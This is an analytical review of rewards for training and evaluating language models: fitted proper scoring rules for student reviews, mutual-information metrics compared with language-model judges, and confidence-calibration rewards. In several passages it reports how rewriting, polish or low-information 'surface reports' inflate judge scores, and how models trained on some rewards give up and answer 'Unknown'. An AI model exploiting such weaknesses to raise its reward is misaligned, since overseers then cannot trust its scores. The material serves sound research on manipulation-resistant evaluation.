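All four rules are proper, so the differences in their error come from which proper rule was chosen. But the fall from 9.54 to 1.73 overstates the benefit of fitting individual tables. The V-shaped scores did worse than a constant because nobody had adjusted them to the instructor's scale. Shifting and rescaling them would keep the rule proper and, with a correlation of 0.29, reduce its error to 3.74 × (1 − 0.29²), or about 3.4. That two-parameter adjustment would account for roughly 6.1 of the 7.8 points, leaving 1.7 for the fitted tables.

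These calculations are approximate, because the published figures can't all describe a single pool of 516 reviews. The fitted rule's squared error is 53.8% lower than the constant's, but its squared correlation is 51.4%, and on a single set of data the reduction in error can't exceed the squared correlation. Averaging results over assignments could explain the difference.

The same method fits scores from a language-model judge about as well as it fits an instructor's. When Lu and colleagues replaced the instructor's scores with the judge's, the fitted tables had an error of 2.00 and a Pearson correlation of 0.71.

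### The rule that rewards effort

Scoring only the best-known fact gives students the strongest reason to find something out, but its scores agree least with the instructor's. Both results occur because the rule makes the whole mark depend on one verdict, usually the most surprising one in the review. Suppose 80% of submissions have a correct base case and a student writes that the base case in this one is wrong. The score is 10 if the instructor agrees and 3.75 otherwise, whatever else the review contains. An instructor reads the rest of the review too, and doesn't normally take off six points out of ten for one disagreement.

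Wu and Hartline also found this pattern in students' numerical reviews of homework. In the two algorithms classes, a quadratic score averaged over all criteria had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 with the instructor's marks for these reviews. Scoring only the criterion on which a student expected to do best gave correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. The instructor apparently marked reviews by their distance from the right answer on every criterion, much like the quadratic score.

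In written reviews the difference was less consistent. Taking the best-known fact within each topic and averaging over topics lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.58 in the first algorithms class but hardly changed it in the other two. In the graduate class, this rule had the highest correlation with course grades of any rule, 0.77. Scoring the best-known fact within each topic may therefore be an acceptable compromise between effort and fidelity, unlike scoring one fact in the whole review.

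### What 23 reviews per assignment can establish

The paper by Lu and colleagues doesn't report an unconstrained fit of the same form or a test on reviews left out of the fitting. A workshop version, *Aligned Textual Scoring Rule*, gives the method a slightly different name, and its abstract mentions only the comparison with earlier methods. Xu and colleagues still cited the 2025 paper when they discussed the rule in August 2026, and they didn't include the rule in their experiments.

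The missing test matters because the tables are large and each assignment has few reviews, about 23 on average. With six numbers for each of 10 to 12 facts, the tables hold 60 to 72 numbers. Adding a point to one table and subtracting it from another changes nothing, so 51 to 61 of these numbers are independent.

Without the properness inequalities, a fit with this many numbers could reproduce nearly every mark exactly. The only exceptions would be where two reviews of the same submission make the same claims but received different marks, or where the limits on the total prevent an exact match. The error on the fitted reviews would be close to zero even if the instructor had assigned marks at random. Subtracting that error from 1.73 would therefore attribute almost all of the 1.73 to properness, including the error caused by the instructor's inconsistency and by everything the list of facts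 leaves out.

The inequalities limit the fit, but less than one might think, because a score that depends only on the truth is proper. The tables can therefore give every review of one submission a higher score than every review of another. An assignment has about seven submissions, and the instructor has a separate list of findings for each. If those lists differ enough and the limits on the total allow it, tables that don't use the students' reviews at all can reproduce the average mark for each submission.

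This would look like agreement even if the marks were random. On average, the means of seven groups explain 6/22, or 27%, of the variance among 23 random numbers, so the fitted scores would correlate with the marks at about 0.52. Terms that do use the reviews would raise the correlation further. The sensible pattern in the fitted tables suggests that the reported 0.72 isn't an accident, but it's unclear how much of it would hold up on new reviews.

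Lu and colleagues also point to a regression of the marks on the fitted scores, which gives nearly a 45-degree line, as a sign of a good fit. Least squares guarantees this on the data used for fitting, as long as the limits on the total don't interfere. Stretching or shifting the fitted tables keeps them proper, so if that brought the scores closer to the marks, the fit would already include that change. The regression would be informative on new reviews, where an overfitted rule makes predictions that are too extreme and gives a slope below 1.

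The constraint could increase the error by anywhere from zero to roughly 3.74, which is the error of the best constant. The error of 1.73 isn't an upper limit on the increase, because the best proper rule's error on new reviews may be higher.

### Why 0.72 does not beat the judge's 0.55

The language-model judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the instructor's marks on the same reviews. The judge worked from a written rubric and never saw those marks, whereas the proper tables were chosen to match them, with dozens of adjustable numbers per assignment. The comparison therefore does not show that the proper rule made grading more accurate as well as honest. A comparison using Spearman correlation would have the same problem. The fitted tables reached 0.62, while Xu and colleagues found 0.46 to 0.54 for four unfitted judges on nearly the same data.

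A fair comparison would fit both the judge and the proper rewards to human scores, or fit neither. With neither fitted, the judge is well ahead of the V-shaped average, at 0.55 against 0.29. To fit the judge, a developer could train a regression on its score and the extracted facts, then test the regression and the proper tables on reviews not used to fit either.

A simpler check, using the existing results, would be to correlate the scores from the tables fitted to the judge with the instructor's marks. Those tables have never been adjusted to the instructor's marks, so the correlation would be free of this kind of overfitting. If whatever the tables miss in the judge's scores is unrelated to the instructor's marks, the correlation should be about 0.71 × 0.55 = 0.39. A much higher correlation would suggest that the list of facts captures what the instructor cares about better than the judge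 does.

### The missing control

The essential comparison keeps the facts, the additive form, the limits on the total and the measure of error, and removes only the six inequalities. Several related fits would locate the other losses:

| Reward, fitted to the same marks | What the change from the row above isolates |
|---|---|
| One constant per assignment | – |
| Proper tables that ignore the review | Differences between submissions |
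| Proper tables that use the review | The value of the review under an honesty constraint |
| The same tables without the inequalities | The cost of properness |
| A free reward that uses combinations of facts | The cost of adding up separate scores |
| A free reward that reads the full text | What the list of facts leaves out |

Each reward should be tested on how well it predicts marks for whole submissions left out of the fitting. Leaving out only single reviews would make the test too easy, because other reviews of the same submission would show how generously the instructor marked it.

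An ordinary free fit would probably do terribly in such a test because it would have fitted the noise in the training data, so properness would seem to improve the fit. This would be as misleading as the opposite result on the reviews used for fitting. The free and proper versions both need the same kind of penalty on extreme tables, with its strength chosen separately for each by a further split of the training data. The battery simulations showed that a light penalty can produce the improvement that seems to come from a constraint.

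If twenty reviews per assignment are still too few, assignments could share tables. Students reviewed every algorithms assignment under the same three headings (the answer, the proof and clarity), so three shared tables, with 18 numbers in all, could be fitted to 516 reviews. The inequalities about silence depend on the prior, so the shared tables would have to change with the prior in some fixed way, as the V-shaped rule does.

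Shuffling the marks among the reviews of each assignment and refitting the proper tables would show how much agreement arises by chance. If shuffled marks typically gave a correlation of 0.6, the reported 0.72 would be much weaker evidence of real agreement than if they gave 0.3.

Lu and colleagues say that the instructor's marks are not proper and might encourage guessing, but they don't estimate how much, if anything, a student gains by bluffing. With about 11 facts per review, the data contain nearly 5,700 cases in which a student affirmed a fact, denied it or said nothing. Comparing the marks across these cases, with the other facts held constant, would show which of the six inequalities the instructor violates and by how much. If the instructor already marks silence generously enough, requiring the reward to be proper would not reduce its agreement with the instructor's marks.

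### Learning a proper rule with a neural network

Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, tested a learned proper rule on data left out of the fitting. Their target was the profit someone makes by acting on a forecast, not a human score. Each forecast gives a probability for every range of values a quantity could take, such as next month's demand for a product.

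The continuous ranked probability score is a common way to score such forecasts. For any threshold z, a forecast implies a probability that demand will be at most z. The error is the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if demand was at most z and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared errors over all thresholds, so lower is better. A weighted version multiplies the squared error at each threshold by a nonnegative weight w(z). It is still proper, for the same reason that a weighted average of proper rules is.

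Shahroudi and colleagues learn the weights with a neural network. The network represents a curve that can only rise, and its slope at z is the weight w(z). A rising curve has no negative slopes, so every setting of the network gives a proper rule, and training needs no inequality constraints. A final linear step shifts the result and stretches it by a positive factor to match the scale of the target. They prove that no other continuous change of scale keeps a strictly proper rule strictly proper in general. This rules out squaring the quadratic score, which rewarded exaggeration in the earlier example.

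In simulations where the target was itself a weighted score with hidden weights, the network recovered the weights almost perfectly. The more realistic test involved a seafood distributor that has to decide each month how much tuna to buy before it knows the demand. The network learned from 120 months of data and was tested on the next 24. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

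| Rule | Tau, months used for fitting | Tau, new months | Average error, new months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted score | 0.08 | 0.15 | €2.18 million |
| Learned weights | 0.72 | 0.73 | €0.64 million |

These are averages over two subsets of the data. The error in euros has the same weakness as the 9.54 in the homework study, since nobody had converted the unweighted score to the scale of profits. Tau doesn't depend on scale, and its rise is far too large to be chance, because tau between two unrelated rankings of 24 months would usually lie within 0.3 of zero. Tau was also as high on the new months as on the old ones, so the learned rule did not merely memorise its training data.

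This success is partly due to the choice of profit as the target. If a distributor buys the amount with the highest expected profit, no forecast earns more on average than the right one. Profit is therefore already a proper score for forecasts, and requiring a proper reward doesn't exclude anything needed to match it. Any remaining error must come from elsewhere, such as the restriction to weighted scores, the limited data, or the monthly price of tuna, which affects profit but isn't an input to the learned rule. Human marks aren't guaranteed to be proper, because an instructor who marks a review isn't acting on it. Shahroudi and colleagues don't report an unconstrained network either, but in their case it would mainly have measured the loss from using weighted scores instead of some other proper rule.

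Lu and colleagues suggest that flexible learned functions might also suit written reviews, given more training data. Learning the tuna rule meant fitting one curve to 120 months of outcomes, whereas each homework assignment requires fitting 10 to 12 tables to about 23 marks. A more flexible rule would first need many more reviews, or tables that different assignments can share.

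## How far do manipulation-resistant text metrics trail language-model judges?

A proper scoring rule for text requires a list of facts and a trusted verdict on each. A second family of incentive-compatible rewards requires only a reference, which is another person's response to the same task, such as a second review of the same paper. These rewards score a response by the information it shares with the reference, which may contain mistakes as long as its writer worked independently. Researchers usually call these rewards metrics, and they grew out of *peer prediction*, the study of how to reward honest reports that nobody can check.

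### The information two reviews share

Suppose two reviewers each judge whether a paper is sound. Over many papers, their verdicts combine with these frequencies:

| | Reference: "sound" | Reference: "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: "sound" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Candidate: "flawed" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each reviewer says "sound" half the time, so if their verdicts were unrelated, every cell would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Mutual information* measures how far the actual table is from the unrelated one. The standard version, due to Shannon, is the average of

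log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where x is the candidate's response and y is the reference. The ratio is 1.6 when the verdicts agree and 0.4 when they differ, so the average is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19. The *total-variation* version is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two tables, which is ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.30. Both are zero when the responses are unrelated.

According to the *data-processing inequality*, nobody can raise either quantity by rewriting a response without consulting the reference or learning more about the task. The proof for total variation is short. Let d(x, y) = p(x, y) − p(x)p(y), and suppose the rewriter turns x into x′ with probability q(x′ | x). The new difference is

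d′(x′, y) = sum over x of q(x′ | x) × d(x, y).

Positive and negative differences can cancel in this sum, but the sum of their absolute values cannot grow, because the probabilities q add up to 1 for each x. For example, a reviewer who replaces half of all verdicts with coin tosses reduces the total-variation information from 0.30 to 0.15, and one who always says "sound" reduces it to zero.

If a reviewer has not read the paper, their response has zero mutual information with the reference, whether they bluff or stay silent. This holds even if 80% of references say "sound". A reward for simple agreement would, in that case, favour saying "sound" every time.

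Under the inequality, honesty is a best strategy but not the only one. A reviewer who swaps "sound" and "flawed" in every review loses no mutual information, because anyone who knows about the swap can undo it.

### Four ways to estimate it

Reviewers almost never write the same text twice, so nobody can fill in such a table for whole reviews. The metrics use a language model instead.

GEM, which Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, scores a candidate by

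log p(y | x) − log p(y).

A language model computes both terms by predicting the reference word by word, once with the candidate in its prompt and once without. Beforehand, another model summarises both texts in a uniform style, so that a candidate doesn't score higher for matching the reference's style. A variant, GEM-S, adds a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, to both prompts, so that repeating the abstract no longer raises the score.

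When the probabilities are exact, GEM's formula penalises bluffing, because the logarithm of a predicted probability is a proper scoring rule. In the example, someone who says "sound" without reading the paper has an expected score of ½ × ln 1.6 + ½ × ln 0.4 = −0.22. Someone who says nothing scores 0, because the prediction doesn't change.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GPPM slightly earlier. GPPM keeps only the term log p(y | x). The omitted term does not depend on the candidate, so dropping it does not change the incentives. One version, GPPM-J, uses the separate judgments in a review instead of its individual words.

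TVD-MI, from *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025), uses a language model to judge whether two responses come from the same source. The estimate is the share of matched pairs that get a "yes" plus the share of mismatched pairs that get a "no", minus 1. In the example, the best rule is to answer "yes" whenever the verdicts agree, which gives 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.30 and equals the total-variation information. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that no yes-or-no rule can produce an estimate above the true value.

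TVD-MI works with any model that answers questions, but GEM needs the model's word probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. *PromptNCE* (2026) offers an alternative, which is to prompt the model for probabilities.

Xu and colleagues created the fourth metric in 2026 by applying the total-variation approach to single statements. A language model splits the reference into statements and checks which of them the candidate supports, then does the same with references from other tasks. If a candidate review supports six of the ten statements in its own reference and one in ten from the other references, its score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Generic praise tends to support both kinds of reference equally, so it adds little to the score.

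### How much can manipulation gain from an inaccurate estimate?

The data-processing inequality applies to true mutual information, but a developer has only an estimate. Let I be the true value for the original responses and S their expected score, and let I′ and S′ be the same quantities after rewriting. If every expected score is within ε of the true value, then

S′ ≤ I′ + ε ≤ I + ε ≤ S + 2ε.

The middle step is the data-processing inequality. Manipulation can therefore raise the score by at most 2ε. For example, if the true value is 0.30 and ε is 0.05, the original responses might score 0.25 and the rewritten ones 0.35. Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong because the estimate must be accurate for every possible rewriting, including texts unlike any in the language model's training data.

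The two total-variation metrics cannot overestimate mutual information on average, and rewriting responses cannot increase its true value, so S′ ≤ I′ ≤ I. The gain from rewriting, S′ − S, is therefore at most I − S, the amount by which the metric underestimates the original responses, even if the model handles the rewritten ones badly. A hidden instruction that made the model answer "yes" to everything would reduce the score to zero, because the model would also say "yes" to unrelated references. The GEM paper proves a similar result with a single ε for its logarithmic score. But the true mutual information between texts is unknown, so nobody can tell how large these underestimates are.

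None of these bounds covers someone who adds information that is specific to the source but useless. A reviewer could copy dataset names and theorem numbers from the paper, which would make the review easy to match without improving its judgement. Robertson and Koyejo say that such attacks fall outside their guarantee, and they did not test attacks designed to maximise overlap. The four mechanical text changes they tested each raised the average TVD-MI score slightly, by 0.03 to 0.11. Two of these changes inserted short codes derived from the context, which count as shared information when two responses to the same source contain the same code.

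### Agreement with human ratings

In August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared judges and mutual-information metrics on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They measured correlation on the four datasets that have numerical human ratings. Both the judges and the metrics saw a reference. TVD-MI and the statement-level metric both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the table also shows how that model did as a judge. The figures are Spearman correlations with the ratings.

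| Responses | Best of four judges | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | GEM | TVD-MI | Statement-level metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 534 homework reviews | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 165 reviews of project proposals | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 800 news summaries | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 400 medical answers | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The statement-level metric trails the best judge by 0.09 to 0.34, with an average gap of 0.21. Part of this gap comes from the choice of language model. When both the metric and the judge use Claude Haiku 4.5, the average gap falls to 0.16.

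GEM calculated its probabilities with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It still matched the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge on homework reviews, but it did poorly on summaries and medical answers. The original GEM experiment used the same collection of proposal reviews, which an instructor had graded A, B or C. GEM reached 0.43 and GEM-S 0.48, compared with 0.54 for a GPT-4o judge. With about 165 reviews, the 95% interval around 0.48 runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.59, so the difference between GEM-S and the judge could be due to chance.

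That experiment also shows that resistance to manipulation and agreement with raters do not always conflict. Without the step that removes differences in style, GEM's correlation was 0.30. The instructor apparently cared more about content than style, so ignoring style raised the correlation.

### Thirty attempts at manipulation

Xu and colleagues also altered the responses and scored them again. Their six manipulations were rephrasing, adding meaningless filler, and rewriting opinions to be more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme. A metric failed a manipulation test if its average score rose significantly. Their six degradations were replacing a response with one from another task, deleting every other sentence, deleting sentences and having a model fill the gaps, rewriting the response from superficial information, compressing it severely, and reversing its verdict. A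 metric failed a degradation test if its score did not fall significantly. Not every change suited every dataset, so there were 30 manipulation tests and 37 degradation tests.

| Metric | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations that did not lower it (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| Statement-level metric | 0 | 3 |

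Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none as part of the total-variation metrics, so the difference comes from how the model is used.

A perfect record against manipulation can be misleading, because a reward that gave every response the same score would also have one. Such a reward would fail all 37 degradation tests, and TVD-MI failed 15 of them. Noise also helps a metric pass, because a rise in score within the margin of error doesn't count as a failure. TVD-MI passed when filler raised its score on news summaries by 0.12 standard deviations, because the margin was 0.13. One judge failed when rephrasing raised its score on homework reviews by 0.09, because the margin was 0.08. The statement-level metric's record is more convincing, since its margins are usually narrower and its score fell under nearly all the degradations.

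GEM failed mostly on reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, where five of the six manipulations raised its scores, though the gains were small. Rephrasing added 0.07 standard deviations to GEM's score, compared with 0.25 for a judge using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original GEM experiment found no significant gain from rephrasing, perhaps because its prompts mainly asked for better language, while the 2026 prompt also let the model reorganise the review.

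Hedging every claim in answers to general questions raised the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge's score by 0.48 standard deviations, and making every claim extreme raised it by 0.40. These changes are opposites, so the judge was probably responding to the polish that any rewriting by a language model adds. Human raters may like polish too, but nobody collected their ratings of the rewritten answers, so it is unclear how much of the increase would also appear in human scores.

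The tests used only manipulations fixed in advance, whereas training in effect searches for new ones. Zero successes in 30 tests is good evidence that common tricks fail, but much weaker evidence that manipulations found during training would also fail.

### Degraded responses that scored higher

Language-model judges reliably penalize missing sentences but can overrate a response whose author had little information. In the original GEM experiment, deleting every other sentence of a conference review lowered the GPT-4o judge's score by 1.29 standard deviations and GEM's by 0.40. When a language model wrote the review from the abstract alone, the judge's score rose by 0.72, while the GEM-S score fell by 0.57.

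The 2026 tests included similar "surface reports", which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from an abstract, a question, or the headline and first paragraph of a news story. A judge using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these reports 0.28 standard deviations higher than the originals for news summaries, 0.69 higher for general questions and 1.18 higher for medical questions. None of the three mutual-information metrics scored the surface reports significantly higher than the originals on any dataset.

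The largest of these figures are the hardest to interpret. A modern language model may know the answer to a medical question without further material, so some of the supposedly degraded answers may have been better than the originals, and the judge may have been right to prefer them. The news result is smaller, but it is stronger evidence of a fault in the judge, because someone who has seen only the first paragraph of a story cannot summarise the rest.

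### What the gap in correlation measures

Because nobody fitted either these metrics or the judges to the human ratings, the gap between them combines several effects and does not measure how much agreement is lost by requiring resistance to manipulation.

A judge's prompt asks about quality, which is what the raters scored, whereas mutual-information metrics measure shared information. The results also depend on which information the metric counts. In the GEM paper's test on reviews of conference papers, several large language models scored higher on GEM than the human reviewers. The human reviewers scored highest once the metric ignored strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated.

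TVD-MI can measure something far from quality. On ICLR reviews, replacing a review with one of a different paper lowered the TVD-MI score by about nine standard deviations, but reversing the review's verdict had no significant effect. Good and bad reviews both make clear which paper they discuss. If almost all the reviews of the proposals did too, their scores would hardly vary with quality, which may explain the correlation of 0.04.

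Xu and colleagues tested 12 ways of estimating mutual information, and their correlations on the proposal reviews ranged from −0.40 to 0.48. The method with the lowest correlation estimates a ratio r, which is how many times more likely the reference becomes given the candidate review. One of its two formulas scores a review at ½ × |1 − 1/r|. A review that makes the reference eight times more likely scores 0.44, while one that makes it eight times less likely scores 3.5. With exact ratios, these scores average out to the true mutual information, but they grade individual reviews nearly backwards.

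Noise may explain part of the gap. The statement-level score varies with the model's answers, how it splits the reference, and which unrelated references it happens to use. Random variation in a score multiplies its correlation by the square root of the share of variance that is not random. If half the variance in the homework scores were noise, removing it would raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.20/√0.5 = 0.28. Repeated calls to the model could show how much of the gap comes from noise.

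**The lack of fitting.** A developer could train the yes-or-no step of a total-variation metric to match human ratings. The metric's average score would still not exceed the true mutual information, because that limit holds for any such step. But the bound on manipulation, I − S, would widen as the step moved away from the one that estimates information best. Fitting would therefore give up some guaranteed resistance to gain agreement, and measuring this tradeoff would give a much better estimate of how much agreement is lost to the constraint. Xu and colleagues leave jointly optimising agreement and resistance without ground truth to future work.

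The TVD-MI paper does not show how far its metric trails language-model judges in agreement with human raters, because it measured accuracy without human ratings. Robertson and Koyejo instructed some agents to be faithful and others to distort or skimp, then tested whether pairs of faithful responses scored higher than mixed pairs. Averaged over ten datasets, TVD-MI ordered the pairs correctly 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a judge with access to the source. On news summaries, that judge gave human-written references an average score of 0.23 and summaries with an invented conspiracy theory 0.70. TVD-MI gave the references 0.64 and the conspiracy summaries 0.62, so it ranked them in the right order but barely separated them.

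### Training on shared information

Several projects in 2026 trained language models with scores from this family. They measured correctness rather than agreement with human raters.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used GEM's formula with other models' answers as the references. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on a judge's scores worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

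The same scores agree only weakly with correctness on individual answers. The correlation was 0.10 with the 135-million-parameter model, 0.19 with a 500-million-parameter model and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Training may have succeeded anyway because one of the four models supplying answers was told to deceive, so many pairs probably contrasted an honest answer with a deceptive one. The scores reward answers for sharing information with peers' answers, so they depend on the peers being truthful. When at least half of the four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter scorer favoured the deceptive answers. A 360-million-parameter scorer was more resistant, although its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

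*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, to stop a model from giving in to users who dispute a correct answer. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times and each time predicts how the other answers will divide. An answer scores higher if it is more common than predicted. If 60% of the answers are "true" and the typical prediction was 40%, "true" scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

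After training, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method matched training on the correct answers without using those answers, but it needed considerably more computation than the other methods Mytsyk and colleagues compared.

Mytsyk and colleagues also tried three other peer-prediction rewards. In theory, honest reporting is an equilibrium under all four, meaning that no respondent gains by misreporting if the others are honest. Only two of the four reduced sycophancy, so this guarantee alone did not predict which rewards would work. Both of those give higher rewards for rarer answers, and the researchers conjecture that this causes the improvement.

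Other methods use the same quantities without rewarding shared information between independent responses. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn and treated the last answer as the reference. A response that shares more information with the reference leads to a smaller update, because it needs less correction. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points across three benchmarks.

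*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model's reasoning for making a known reference answer more probable, much as GPPM rewards a review. Rewards based on log probability worked for both short and long answers, while those based on plain probability collapsed on long ones. But on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, the models' reasoning stayed very short, and training largely amounted to imitating the reference answers.

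## What do constraints cost in rewards used to train language models?

Restricting the reward used to train a model can change what the model learns as well as how well the reward matches human raters. Most experiments that compare restricted and unrestricted training rewards use correct answers in place of human ratings, so they measure the loss in accuracy rather than in agreement with raters.

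### A proper score for stated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a guess can raise the reward but never lower it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR, a method that has the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence (the Brier score) from the reward. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

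If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so reporting confidence honestly is best. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the best answer to give is the most likely one.

This result depends on the weight k of the confidence term. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). When k is 2, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The model therefore does better by answering wrongly on purpose, even though the confidence score is still proper.

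*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for avoiding this. The confidence score must be proper, and a correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. With the Brier score, a correct answer earns 1 − k + 2kq more than a wrong one, where k is the score's weight and q is the stated confidence. This difference is never negative if k is at most 1. With a logarithmic score, the difference falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no weight meets the condition unless the designer excludes very low confidences.

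Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, its average score over all values of t, weighted by 2(1 − t), equals the RLCR reward. Training on this reward therefore penalises bluffing at many levels of risk.

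### What happened to accuracy

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about several passages of text, after removing some of the passages that contained the answers. They trained another copy on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with the plain reward for correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

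| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, plain | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy changed little, and calibration improved everywhere. Prompting the plain model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The RLCR model wrote 249 tokens per answer instead of 92, mostly to discuss its uncertainty. Without that discussion, it wrote 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09.

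In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found larger losses on hard problems. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, plain reward | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |
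| Average | 57.4% | 56.5% |

The plain model in this table also had to state a confidence. When it didn't, its average accuracy was 60.4%, which is 3.9 points higher than RLCR's. About 3 of those points come from asking for a confidence, and only 0.9 from the reward. The AIME contests have 30 questions a year, so the two AIME losses amount to about two questions and one question. But RLCR also lost accuracy on programming tasks, from 32.0% to 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 27.8% to 24.8% on another.

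The formula for the expected reward suggests why RLCR might hurt accuracy on hard problems. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 to the plain reward but only 0.03 (0.2² − 0.1²) to RLCR's. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to RLCR's. RLCR therefore rewards improvement less on questions the model usually gets wrong and more on those it usually gets right. The training algorithm rescales rewards among answers to the same question, which may offset part of this effect.

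Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several rewards, and their results are consistent with this explanation. The second column of the table gives the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer when the model states a confidence of 10%, and the other columns give accuracy on questions of medium difficulty.

| Reward | Right minus wrong at 10% confidence | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA with passages removed |
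|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 0.20 | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.11 | 74.6% | 22.6% | 40.0% |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | −0.60 | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| Correctness + log score | −1.20 | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Brier score alone | −0.80 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When wrong answers could earn more than right ones, the model often stopped trying to answer some questions and wrote "Unknown" with zero confidence instead. On HotpotQA with passages removed, doubling the Brier weight reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 20% to 10% on hard ones. The same reward caused no visible harm on BigMath, so allowing wrong answers to earn more than right ones risks this collapse but does not guarantee it.

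The model trained on the hybrid reward lost 17 points on DeepMath, even though the reward meets the condition. Unstable training could explain a single result of this size, but the hybrid also gives the weakest incentive to be right at low confidence of all the rewards that meet the condition. The condition guarantees something only about the best strategy, which training may not find.

Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model. If confident responses are more often correct, making correct responses more common also raises average confidence, when an overconfident model needs to lower it. Their calculation compares confidence with a fixed accuracy, although higher accuracy would also reduce overconfidence. The conflict therefore concerns how the model changes during training and is compatible with the proof that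 the optimum combines the best answer with honest confidence.

Their solution is to reward the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. This recovered the accuracy, raising the average to 60.8%, with a calibration error of 0.128 against RLCR's 0.139. However, they score confidence by its absolute distance from a target that combines whether the answer was correct with the share of sampled answers that were correct. This isn't a proper scoring rule, so it no longer guarantees that honest confidence is rewarded most. If the two parts have equal weight and the model is right 80% of the time, the target is 0.9 for right answers and 0.4 for wrong ones, and the best confidence to state is 0.9 rather than 0.8.

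A smaller weight on confidence may have much the same effect while keeping the reward proper. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained models to list three answers, each with its own confidence. Its reward adds up the correct answers but averages the three Brier scores, so each answer's confidence has a weight of one third. Adding the confidence term changed the average number of correct answers from 0.79 to 0.77 on medical diagnosis and from 1.35 to 1.38 on programming, and left it at 0.27 on HotpotQA.

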